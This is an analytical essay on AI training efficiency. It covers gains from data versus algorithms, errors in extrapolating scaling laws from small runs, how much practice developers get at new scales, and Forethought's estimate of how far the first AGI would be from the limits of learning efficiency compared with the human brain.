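Comparisons of training methods usually use the same training text throughout, so they don't measure gains from better text. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain his estimate of tenfold progress a year. At that rate, methods would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, but the two have broadly similar designs. He suspects that much of the progress comes from better filtering of the training text and from text that other AI models wrote.

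Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 1e19 FLOP per model.

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, so Patel and Han instead compared scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 training text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a gain of only 3.7.

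The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, drew on a much larger part of the web, from which a trained program picked out text likely to improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han consider the gains from recipes and text mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But together the two changes saved less compute than their separate gains suggest. Those gains, 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold, multiply to about 44-fold, while the combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap between parts of the transformer.

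The choice of tests also affects the result. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText, even though it was larger and more varied. Most of the tests were in ordinary English, so they may have measured little of what models learned from code or patents. Patel and Han expect that programming tests would have produced very different numbers.

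The result doesn't contradict the finding that the transformer was the largest single advance. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so they never measured the gain over the LSTM. Both studies found fairly small gains from later changes to the transformer in small runs. The two studies differ more on data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older collections of web text came within a factor of three of each other, although that study claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection.

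Older models provide a less controlled comparison. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of everyday reasoning. A reader of Byrnes's post presents this as a gain that didn't come from text generated by other models or written specially for training. Byrnes suggests that Gopher had better training text, including about 20 times as much from books. Because the models differed in both text and methods, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

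Byrnes also looked at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, roughly 600 times less. He suggests one way to divide the saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

These are rough guesses chosen to fit the total, not separate measurements, but they show that better data could be the largest factor even when the other improvements are large.

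Part of the disagreement is about what counts as data. When one model writes training text for another, the improvement depends on both the text and the method that produced it. Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, because its training exercises are useless without an algorithm that can learn from them.

The gain from better data may shrink as models grow. Patel and Han think careful data selection helps small models most because small models can learn only a little. A large model can learn from a wider mix of text, and heavy filtering may leave so little text that the model has to train on it many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but hurt once enough compute was available.

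Patel and Han's figure of 3.7 may understate how much changes to the model matter at large scales. Many of these changes keep long training runs stable or reduce the memory a model needs, which makes larger runs possible but saves little compute in a small one. A developer who relied only on small experiments could therefore overlook changes that an AGI training run would need, and could also filter the text for that run too heavily.

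## What can developers learn only by training at a given scale?

Developers can't try every choice in a full-size training run, so they test most choices in small runs and extrapolate. If small runs predict large ones well, a developer can prepare for an AGI run without having trained at that scale. If small runs predict poorly, the first AGI may contain expensive mistakes that nobody could have noticed earlier.

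### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The best-known error from extrapolating small runs is Kaplan's rule for dividing extra compute between model size and training text, which put too much into model size. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the rule from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Under the rule, the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. It influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

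In March 2022, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind corrected the exponent to about 0.5, then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. Kaplan's rule had stood for a little over two years. At fivefold annual growth, the compute of leading training runs would have risen about thirtyfold in that time.

Peter Barnett of MIRI estimates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) that Hoffmann's scaling experiments took about 1e23 FLOP in total. That is less than a fifth of the 5.9e23 FLOP used to train Chinchilla.

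Much smaller runs could have revealed the error. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected the method step by step.

| Method | Best model size grows as | Increase in size for ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | C^0.84 | 6.8× |
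| Count the compute used by the last layer | C^0.71 | 5.1× |
| Also shorten the warmup | C^0.60 | 4.0× |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | C^0.57 | 3.7× |
| Drop that schedule, but tune the settings for each model size | C^0.50 | 3.1× |

The exponent in the first row is higher than Kaplan's 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already partly corrected for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each parameter update.

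The mistakes mattered most for the smallest models. When Kaplan's team counted compute, it left out each language model's last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a prediction of the next token. That layer accounted for only about 10% of total compute in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest.

During warmup, the opening stretch of training, the developer gradually raises the size of each change to the parameters. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 10 million parameters should train on about 200 million tokens in total, which is an eighth of the length of that warmup. The batches were also so large that the small models had time for only a few hundred changes to their parameters. The small models therefore performed worse than they could have, while the larger ones were affected much less.

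Porian and colleagues fitted their rule to runs of at most about 2.6e19 FLOP, yet it closely matches one that Hoffmann's team had tested at 23,000 times that scale. Kaplan's team could therefore probably have found the right rule without larger runs, but Porian and colleagues already knew which answer to look for. Hoffmann's team had blamed the error in Kaplan's rule on the learning-rate schedule, which turned out to matter little. Larger experiments therefore gave developers a better rule before anybody understood what was wrong with Kaplan's.

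Developers still have to extrapolate how to split compute between parameters and training tokens. For Llama 3, Meta ran experiments of up to 1e22 FLOP and estimated that a model trained with about 4e25 FLOP should use roughly 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla figure. Meta's estimate of this ratio rises by about 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, reaching 56 tokens per parameter at 1e28 FLOP. The best model at that scale would then have about 5.5 trillion parameters, instead of the 9 trillion calculated from the Chinchilla rule. An error of that size would waste far less compute than following Kaplan's rule would, because performance changes slowly near the best split.

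### Learning rates and batch sizes

The learning rate sets how much each step of training changes a model's parameters. If it is too low, the model learns slowly, and if it is too high, the changes overshoot and training can fail. The best rate usually changes with the size of the model, so the one that worked best in a small run may be a poor choice for a large one.

Researchers have found ways to correct for this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model research, describes one from 2021 called maximal update parametrization, or µP. It rescales a model's starting values and learning rates according to its width (roughly how many numbers each layer passes to the next). A developer can then find the best learning rate in a narrow model and use it in a wide one.

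*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) reports a test of µP on mixture-of-experts models. The best learning rate changed as the models grew wider without µP, but with it, the best rate for a model with 0.3 billion active parameters was also the best for one eight times as wide, with 3.6 billion. If the training text grew in proportion to the active parameters, this twelvefold increase in active parameters would require about 144 times as much compute. To stay within that 144-fold range when preparing for a run of 1e28 FLOP, a developer would need test runs of about 7e25 FLOP, more than three times GPT-4's training compute.

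Developers can use much smaller tests if they trust µP beyond the range where anyone has checked it. But they scale up more than width. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) finds that the best settings from a short run don't carry over unchanged to a longer one, so developers also need to correct for the amount of text. The Step Law, another method in the survey, predicts the best learning rate and batch size from the number of parameters and the amount of text.

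A poor learning rate can also spoil other experiments. Developers often train small models on several collections of text to find out which one a large model should use. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared the rankings of such collections from GPT-2 Small with those from a well-tuned GPT-2 Large, about six times its size. With a low learning rate, the small model's rankings stayed stable across batch sizes and training lengths. That is encouraging, but GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, and heavy filtering that helps a small model can hurt a large one.

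Developers can use small runs to predict learning rates and batch sizes for larger ones fairly well if they apply the right corrections. Kaplan's error came partly from using the same settings for models of very different sizes, and developers now know to avoid that.

### Stability, routing and hardware

Small runs are a weaker guide to problems that appear only after a long time or on many chips.

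Numerical stability is one thing developers can fully test only by training at scale. Chips round every number they store, and they round more coarsely in 8-bit formats. Rounding errors can build up until the model suddenly gets worse. A short run will expose a format that fails immediately, but it may end before a slower problem appears. Barnett's figures suggest that researchers are testing 8-bit formats at growing scales. A 2022 study used about 5.5e21 FLOP, and FP8-LM, a 2023 study, used about 1.1e23. Both are far below Grok 4's 5e26.

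Mixture-of-experts models can also lose time to uneven routing. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. If the router favors some experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. When each chip holds one expert and the busiest expert receives twice the average number of tokens, the other chips spend about half their time waiting. A small model that fits on one machine can show whether the router favors some experts, but not how much time a large cluster would lose. A good learning rate doesn't guarantee balanced routing, so the learning-rate test in *Let's Scale Step by Step* doesn't rule out this loss.

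Developers also need to divide a large model and its training text among many chips. Better ways of doing so often leave the calculation mathematically unchanged, so researchers can show that they work with a brief test, but the test requires a lot of hardware. Barnett found that nine of the 36 inventions he studied took a negligible number of FLOP to develop. One of them, a method for combining several ways of dividing up a model, required hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

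A developer can't test such methods at full size before the cluster exists, but can learn a good deal within days of turning it on, so this kind of inefficiency should shrink quickly.

Hardware failures become more frequent as clusters grow. Suppose each chip interrupts training once every five years on average. A machine with eight chips would run for about seven and a half months between interruptions, and a cluster of 100,000 chips for about 26 minutes. A developer can calculate this interval from experience with smaller clusters and save copies of the model often enough to limit how much training is lost. Faults in the network that connects the chips are harder to predict, since some may appear only when the whole cluster is busy.

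### Reinforcement learning and the case of GPT-5

Reinforcement learning is probably harder to prepare for, since small models may never succeed at a large model's tasks. In the clearest recent case, OpenAI seems to have held back from training GPT-5 at a larger scale because its methods weren't ready.

According to Epoch AI, the post-training methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. If a model like GPT-4.5 cost $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training, a developer using the new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the original total.

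OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. Developers have to test post-training methods repeatedly, and each test takes more time and compute with a larger model because the model must attempt the training tasks. They also need many good tasks, which take time to design. Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at programming, and people had expected a model called GPT-5 since 2023. OpenAI therefore seems to have scaled up post-training on a smaller model and released the result as GPT-5 in August 2025.

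OpenAI hasn't published either model's training compute, so this account is an inference. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which may have affected the decision. Epoch AI doubts this was the main reason, since OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it into a smaller one.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run yet, which fits the idea that the return to a smaller scale was temporary. Astra appeared about two years after the first reasoning models, so OpenAI may have needed up to that long to make the new methods work at its largest scale, though the delay could also have had other causes, such as waiting for new chips.

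The case supports the premise that developers must learn how to use a new scale. But a developer whose methods don't yet work well on its largest models can avoid this by training a smaller one, as OpenAI apparently did. If a smaller model is enough for AGI, the first AGI could be fairly efficient because its developer chose a familiar scale.

### How much practice do developers get?

If the compute of a developer's largest run grows g-fold each year, the time it has spent within a factor F of its current largest run is:

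years of practice = ln(F) ÷ ln(g)

At fivefold growth, this gives 1.4 years within a factor of ten and 2.9 years within a factor of 100. Slower growth leaves more time:

| Distance from the largest run | 5× growth a year | 3.6× | 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 8 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| Within a factor of 10 | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Within a factor of 100 | 2.9 years | 3.6 years | 5.0 years |

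A developer couldn't complete a nine-month training run in eight months. In 1.4 years, it could complete five three-month runs one after another, but only one nine-month run.

Developers of the best models have sometimes had more practice at a given scale than the formula suggests. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The developers of those leading models therefore had almost four times as long near GPT-4's scale as the time shown in the first row of the table.

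Developers have had much less time to practice post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, they would spend only four months in each tenfold range. Epoch AI expected the pace to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon take up a large part of the total budget.

More research compute doesn't necessarily give a developer more practice at the largest scale. Suppose a developer has 1e27 FLOP for research in one year and its largest model takes 1e26 FLOP to train, so it has enough for ten such runs. If both numbers grow fivefold, it still has enough for only ten of the largest runs. It could now repeat last year's largest run fifty times, but each would be only a fifth the size of the new largest run. Forethought makes the same point about experiments that use as much compute as the best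 models of their time, and considers these the most important kind.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and was on course to spend $9 billion in 2025, including both experiments and final training runs. GPT-4.5's final run may have cost between $200 million and $500 million, or 4% to 10% of the 2024 budget. A budget that size could have paid for one such run with at least 90% left for experiments and other models, or for 10 to 25 such runs and nothing else.

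The same money would buy 1,000 to 2,500 runs at a hundredth of that size. One outside observer, who has no inside knowledge, guesses that leading developers usually test new training algorithms in runs at least a hundredth the size of the final one. If that's right, developers can test many ideas at the small end of this range but must choose carefully which ones to try near full size.

OpenAI's budget also grew more slowly than the largest training runs. It rose 1.8-fold, from $5 billion to $9 billion, or about 2.7-fold in compute if chips improve 1.5-fold per dollar. If its largest run had grown fivefold in the same year, the number of such runs it could afford would have fallen by almost half.

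### Does each new scale offer easy gains?

Having little practice at a new scale matters most if each new scale has easy improvements to find. Forethought suggests that researchers have been finding such improvements as hardware grew, and cites two studies of image recognition as support. One found that software efficiency doubled every nine months, the other every 16 months.

The slower figure comes from OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). It measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less. Because the required performance stayed the same, this method should mostly leave out improvements that work only at larger scales.

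The faster figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), an Epoch AI study by Erdil and Besiroglu. Erdil and Besiroglu collected published results from more than 100 models and fitted a formula that relates accuracy to compute, data and year. The data include models trained at the scales their developers chose, so the estimate could also capture improvements that depend on scale. Forethought attributes the difference to those improvements and uses the ratio of 9 to 16 in its model of future AI progress.

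But the two estimates may not really differ. Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 25.4 months, which includes 16.

One of Erdil and Besiroglu's own explanations for the gap is that AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, which older designs can reach with fairly little extra compute, so later improvements look smaller. Two results count against this. Their estimate of the doubling time for a fixed accuracy of 60%, slightly below AlexNet's, is 7.7 months, and Hernandez and Brown got 17 months for a harder target, the accuracy of a 2015 model called ResNet-50. The first result also counts against Forethought's explanation, since fixing the target in Epoch AI's study didn't give a doubling time near 16 months.

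Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that their method captures gains from faster software libraries. This is unlikely to explain much, because faster libraries carry out the same operations in less time, and both studies mostly counted operations.

Differences in tuning could matter more. Hernandez and Brown retrained the models with few adjustments, and smoothing the learning-rate schedule often raised the measured efficiency of newer designs two- to fourfold. If efficiency doubled every nine months, it would rise about 650-fold over seven years, roughly 15 times the 44-fold gain they found. If better tuning added another factor of four, that 15-fold gap would shrink to roughly fourfold.

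The choice of task matters even more. When Hernandez and Brown applied their fixed-performance method to machine translation, they found a 61-fold efficiency gain in three years, doubling every six months, which is faster than Epoch AI's estimate for images. The difference between doubling times of nine and 16 months is therefore weak evidence for easy gains at new scales, though some gains do depend on scale, as with the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs.

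Repeated runs provide more direct evidence that practice helps. OpenAI trained a program to play the video game Dota 2, then trained another within two months that reached the same performance with a fifth of the compute. Hernandez and Brown warn that this was one group's work over a very short period. The result still suggests that a first large run can waste a lot of compute that developers can save in the next, but the waste may have come from their inexperience with the task as much as with the scale.

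### How much compute did past inventions need?

Barnett's study tests how much researchers have depended on large experiments. He listed 36 inventions that developers used to pre-train the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how much compute the experiments in its original paper used and how fast their hardware was.

| Invention | Year | Compute in the original experiments (FLOP) |
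|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4e19 |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6e19 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2e20 |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2e23 |
| Multi-token prediction (learning to predict several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9e23 |

About half of the inventions would have been possible if each researcher had been limited to either the amount of compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s. Even the largest experiment in the list used less than a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

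The compute used to develop inventions that took a significant number of FLOP grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while the compute used in leading training runs grew about fivefold. The experiments behind new inventions therefore roughly halved in size each year relative to the largest models. If Barnett's trend continues, the median would reach 1e24 FLOP in 2028, a ten-thousandth of the 1e28 that Forethought assumes for ASARA.

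These figures may understate how much compute researchers needed in practice. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and Barnett generally didn't count later work that checked whether an invention still helped in larger models. He also had no data on inventions that companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with less compute might have found ways to make the same discoveries using less.

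The missing checks are especially important here, because someone who believes that experience at scale is essential can accept that researchers find ideas in small experiments and still argue that only tests near the largest scale show which ideas are worth using. Developers need at least some such tests, since some optimizers that perform equally well in small runs perform differently in larger ones.

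Developers still use transformers and mixture-of-experts models, which researchers first developed with tiny amounts of compute by today's standards. This is evidence against a strong version of this view, in which only tests at the largest current scale count. If that were true, nothing developers learned at 1e26 FLOP would help them at 1e28, and all past progress would be irrelevant to AGI.

A more moderate claim is easier to defend, namely that most established methods keep working as runs grow, but developers need larger tests to find further improvements and to notice when an old method has stopped helping. If so, developers would begin an AGI run with methods that mostly work. They would be least prepared for reinforcement learning on the largest models, where each test is slow and tests on small models are a poor substitute.

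## How far would the first AGI be from the best achievable efficiency?

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden, writing for Forethought, estimated that ASARA, AI that can fully automate AI research, would be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below the effective limit on training efficiency. The effective limit is the best that any method, known or not, could do with the same compute. At the upper end of the estimate, ASARA's training method would need 1e16 times more compute to match the best possible method. The first 2 to 6 orders of magnitude of improvement would bring ASARA level with human learning, and the other 4 to 10 would take it beyond that level.

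### From the first AGI to human learning

Forethought's estimate of 1e28 FLOP for training ASARA is four orders of magnitude more than the 1e24 FLOP a person uses to learn. Forethought widened this gap to a range of two to six orders of magnitude because both numbers are uncertain.

The division is a fair comparison only if the two learners are equally useful per FLOP once trained. Forethought therefore assumes that ASARA does as much useful AI research per FLOP as a human expert. This fits its definition of ASARA. The training hardware performs about 1e21 FLOP/s, enough to run a million AI workers at 1e15 FLOP/s each. A company with 1,000 researchers could then replace each one with 30 AI workers that each think 30 times as fast.

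The first AGI might not meet this assumption. If it needed 100 parallel attempts to match one expert, and each attempt ran at 1e15 FLOP/s, some of its ability would come from extra running compute. Suppose a tenfold saving in running compute counts as much as a tenfold saving in training compute. The gap would then be six orders of magnitude instead of four. If instead one copy running at 2e13 FLOP/s could match an expert, the gap would be about 2.3 orders of magnitude.

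Without that adjustment, the gap depends on the training compute and the brain estimate as follows:

| Brain's compute (FLOP/s) | Human learning (FLOP) | Gap if AGI takes 1e27 FLOP | 1e28 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 5 orders | 6 | 7 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1e21 | 1e30 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A negative gap means the AI would learn more efficiently than a person. The rows from 1e13 to 1e17 cover the range Carlsmith finds plausible. With training compute fixed at 1e28 FLOP, that range alone gives a gap of two to six orders of magnitude, so Forethought's interval doesn't allow for any uncertainty in training compute. Allowing training compute to vary from 1e27 to 1e29 FLOP widens the gap's range to between one and seven orders of magnitude.

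The last row uses an estimate by the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers. According to *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, he considers even 1e21 FLOP/s too low. Carlsmith thinks the brain's performance is unlikely to take more than 1e21 FLOP/s. He finds the case for a figure below his main range stronger than the case for one above it, and a lower figure would widen the gap. But he warns that the experts he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

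An error in the estimate of the brain's compute would affect the comparison of both training and running compute. On the hardware described above, an ASARA worker uses about 1e15 FLOP/s regardless of how much the brain uses. If the brain uses 1e17 FLOP/s, the training gap falls from four orders of magnitude to two, and ASARA does an expert's work with a hundredth of the brain's running compute. If savings in training and running count equally, the two effects together close the gap.

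In March 2025, Forethought assumed 1e29 FLOP for a future model, which put the gap to human learning at five orders of magnitude and the total gap at 9 to 15. The midpoint of 12 is close to the August estimate's midpoint of 11, but this agreement is weak support for either figure because both include the same 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning.

### Beyond human learning

Forethought gets those further orders from seven ways in which a person's learning might fall short of the best possible:

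| Source of improvement | Possible gain | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of its size | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | calculation from language models |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10, or more | 0.5 to 1 | arithmetic on how people spend their time |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | guess |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | guess |
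| Going beyond the variation between people | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | rough calculation from IQ |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | guess |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | guess |

We can check the gain from relevant data against the time an expert spends on their field. Someone who has studied and worked in a field for ten years, at 40 hours a week, has spent about 20,000 hours (7e7 seconds) on it. That is 7% of the lifetime total of 1e9 seconds, which suggests a gain of about 14. But the expert also needed some of the other hours to learn to speak, read and reason, so the true gain is probably smaller.

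Forethought estimates that, among people, doubling the computation in lifetime learning corresponds to a gain of about 30 IQ points. Combining all the genetic variants that favor intelligence might add more than 100 points. At 30 points per doubling, a 100-point gain would take 3.3 doublings, or about ten times the compute. Nobody has observed a person that far above today's experts, so this extrapolates well beyond the evidence.

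Better data could mean clearer teaching, or demonstrations by an AI that already outperforms every human. In small language models, switching from a 2019 collection of web text to a 2025 collection gave a 12-fold gain, so better data can plausibly improve efficiency by an order of magnitude. But those models started from unselected web pages, while human experts learn partly from textbooks and teachers.

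The brain has physical constraints, but it is hard to say how much they reduce its efficiency. Signals travel slowly across the brain, and each synapse adjusts using only information from nearby, whereas standard AI training adjusts every parameter according to its effect on the final error. A transformer can also apply the same parameters at every position in a text, while the brain can't reuse one set of connections in many places. On the other hand, AI has to work around the limits of chip memory, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and software evolved together.

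Forethought argues that AI could have better learning rules than the brain's because evolution searches blindly and sometimes gets stuck with poor designs. For example, a nerve in the giraffe runs down the neck and back up to end close to where it began. The human genome also holds at most about 1e9 bits, which limits how complicated the brain's learning rules can be. AI could use a far longer program, or have knowledge written into it directly.

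AI systems could coordinate by exchanging their internal numbers instead of putting everything into words, which might make a large team much more capable. But this wouldn't reduce the compute needed to train any one member of the team, so the gain may not belong in an estimate of training efficiency.

One critic asked why the gain from data quality should be at most 300-fold, rather than 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people with relevant expertise, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He accepted that the range probably understates the uncertainty, and said the figure for better learning rules was a catch-all for improvements that nobody had listed. The list is therefore stronger evidence that human learning can be improved on than it is evidence of how large the improvement could be.

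### Does the brain get too little data?

More data accounts for up to five of the 14 orders of magnitude in the table. Forethought applies the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. It treats the brain's roughly 1e14 synapses as parameters and assumes that a person takes in one data point a second, or 1e9 in thirty years. A network that large should get 2e15 data points under the rule, two million times as many as a person takes in.

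The waste in compute is smaller than two million, because a better-balanced learner would be a smaller network with somewhat more data. Its size follows from the formula for loss that Hoffmann's team fitted to language models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With the brain's values of N and D, the term for model size is 0.007 and the term for data is 1.24, so almost all the loss that could be removed comes from lack of data.

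The model that reaches the same loss with the least training compute has about 2.6e8 parameters and trains on about 8.4e9 tokens. By the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, training it takes 1.3e19 FLOP, compared with 6e23 for the brain-sized network. That is about 47,000 times less compute, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. Forethought gets about 4.5 orders of magnitude from a similar calculation.

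Taken literally, this result implies that a model trained with about an eightieth of GPT-2's compute would match a human brain, which is absurd. The formula describes how well language models predict web text, so Forethought can reasonably use only the ratio between the two amounts of compute. But if the formula is so wrong about what a brain can do, there is little reason to trust its ratio either.

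The result also depends on what counts as a data point. If a person takes in 100 data points a second instead of one, the same formula gives a saving of 3.1 orders of magnitude. Sight alone delivers far more than one data point a second, although much of it is repetitive, and nobody knows how to convert it into tokens.

Forethought notes that the brain may follow a different scaling rule. It still expects a large gain because no animal lives for thousands of years, so evolution couldn't have given the brain more data even if more would have helped. But a large brain may also be a good way to learn from scarce experience, since larger networks learn more from each example. An AI could use a smaller network instead only if more examples exist. They do for ordinary text, but there are few records of, say, decisions made over years of running a company.

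The brain probably gets less data than would be ideal, but the gain from fixing this could be anywhere from very little to the full five orders of magnitude. The other factors on the list add up to 3 to 9 orders.

### Adding up the factors

An early version of the August paper gave the upper end of the sum as 12 orders. A reader added the seven upper bounds and got 14:

5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 14

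Davidson corrected the sum but kept the final upper bound at 10. Forethought says it chose a number below the sum because 14 seems extremely high and some gains may appear under more than one heading.

The reader didn't find 14 orders of magnitude so extreme, because the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started much worse than anything evolution had produced, while this estimate starts from the human brain.

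If some gains overlap, the lower bound should fall too, but Forethought left it at 4 orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements to language models, the gain on a logarithmic scale was about two-thirds of what the separate gains predicted. The same reduction would turn Forethought's range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude into about 2.7 to 9.4. Nobody knows whether improvements over the brain would overlap to the same degree.

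The exchange also showed that a comparison with past progress was misleading. Forethought had urged caution about its range because it far exceeds anything in the historical record. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and found no clear case of a much larger gain. The reader pointed out that this is a downward gain (the same capability for less compute), while Forethought was estimating upward gains (more capability for the same compute).

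Downward gains reach their limit much sooner than upward gains. Reducing 1e28 FLOP by 16 orders of magnitude leaves 1e12 FLOP, which is only enough for a model with 100 billion parameters to process five tokens. No method could train an AGI with so little. An upward gain of 16 orders of magnitude would mean using 1e28 FLOP to achieve what would take the original method 1e44 FLOP. That may also be impossible, but we can't rule it out with simple arithmetic.

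Davidson agreed that the point weakens the argument against a high upper bound. He knew of no data on upward gains, but suggested a way to measure them. Researchers could use today's methods to train the best model they can with GPT-2's compute, then extrapolate the scaling curves from GPT-2's time to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match it. Even a precise result would measure only past progress, so it would not establish the limit.

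Forethought's total also combines the two kinds of gain. Matching human learning is a downward gain, because it means reaching an expert's ability with 1e24 FLOP instead of 1e28. The further 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are upward gains. Adding them assumes that a method 10,000 times more efficient at an expert's level would still be 10,000 times more efficient when it used the full 1e28 FLOP. That is true only if the scaling curves are parallel, and the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM shows that they aren't always. With more compute, human learning might improve much faster than AI training, or it might level off. We can't tell which from people, because nobody has a brain 10,000 times larger or a life 10,000 times longer.

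### Is one human lifetime a fair comparison?

The figure of 1e24 FLOP leaves out the layout, learning method and drives that a newborn's brain already has from evolution. The genome holds at most about 1e9 bits, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses, so it can't contain most of what an adult knows. It could still contain an excellent learning method, and developers may have to use a lot of compute on experiments to find one as good. But the 1e28 FLOP for ASARA also covers only one training run, not the research behind it, so it is fair to leave out evolution when comparing single runs. The comparison doesn't show that finding a way to train an AGI with 1e24 FLOP would take little compute.

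Breadth is a bigger problem for the comparison when the system is AGI, because one lifetime of learning produces one expert and AGI by definition can do nearly all experts' work. Suppose AGI has to cover 1,000 occupations, each requiring ten years of specialized training on top of a shared twenty years of general learning. That is 10,020 years of learning, or 334 thirty-year lifetimes, which would take about 3.3e26 FLOP at the central brain estimate. The gap from 1e28 FLOP then shrinks from four orders of magnitude to about 1.5.

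The number of occupations is only an example, and many of them overlap, so the true adjustment could be smaller. ASARA needs only the skills of AI researchers, so a single lifetime is a better comparison for it. Training it on law and medicine as well would be inefficient for its purpose, unless broad knowledge makes it better at research.

### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell has argued in *Brain Efficiency* that computer hardware can surpass the brain's energy efficiency by much less than such estimates suggest. He reasons that if the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the practical physical limits on energy efficiency, hardware could improve by about that much after matching the brain, but if the brain is already near those limits, matching it would use up most of the possible improvement.

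He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who had claimed that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows. Forethought's figures give a similar gap. Forethought takes the minimum energy for erasing a bit, assumes ten erasures per operation on 8-bit numbers, and gets a limit of 3e19 FLOP per joule. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 5e13 FLOP per joule, which is 600,000 times less.

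In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell instead counts the brain's synaptic operations, which he estimates at perhaps 1e14 a second on 10 watts. A millionfold improvement in energy efficiency would leave about one electronvolt for each operation, which he considers too little for a conventional computer to work reliably. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory use less, but he expects them to be very large, fragile or expensive.

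*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects Cannell's conclusion that the brain is near those limits, though Cannell later made clear that he meant the limits for conventional computers. The physicist David Wolpert expects the brain to be far from the theoretical limits in at least one respect, according to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). A neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fiber that carries its signals. But Wolpert has also found that some processes in cells, such as making proteins, are very efficient.

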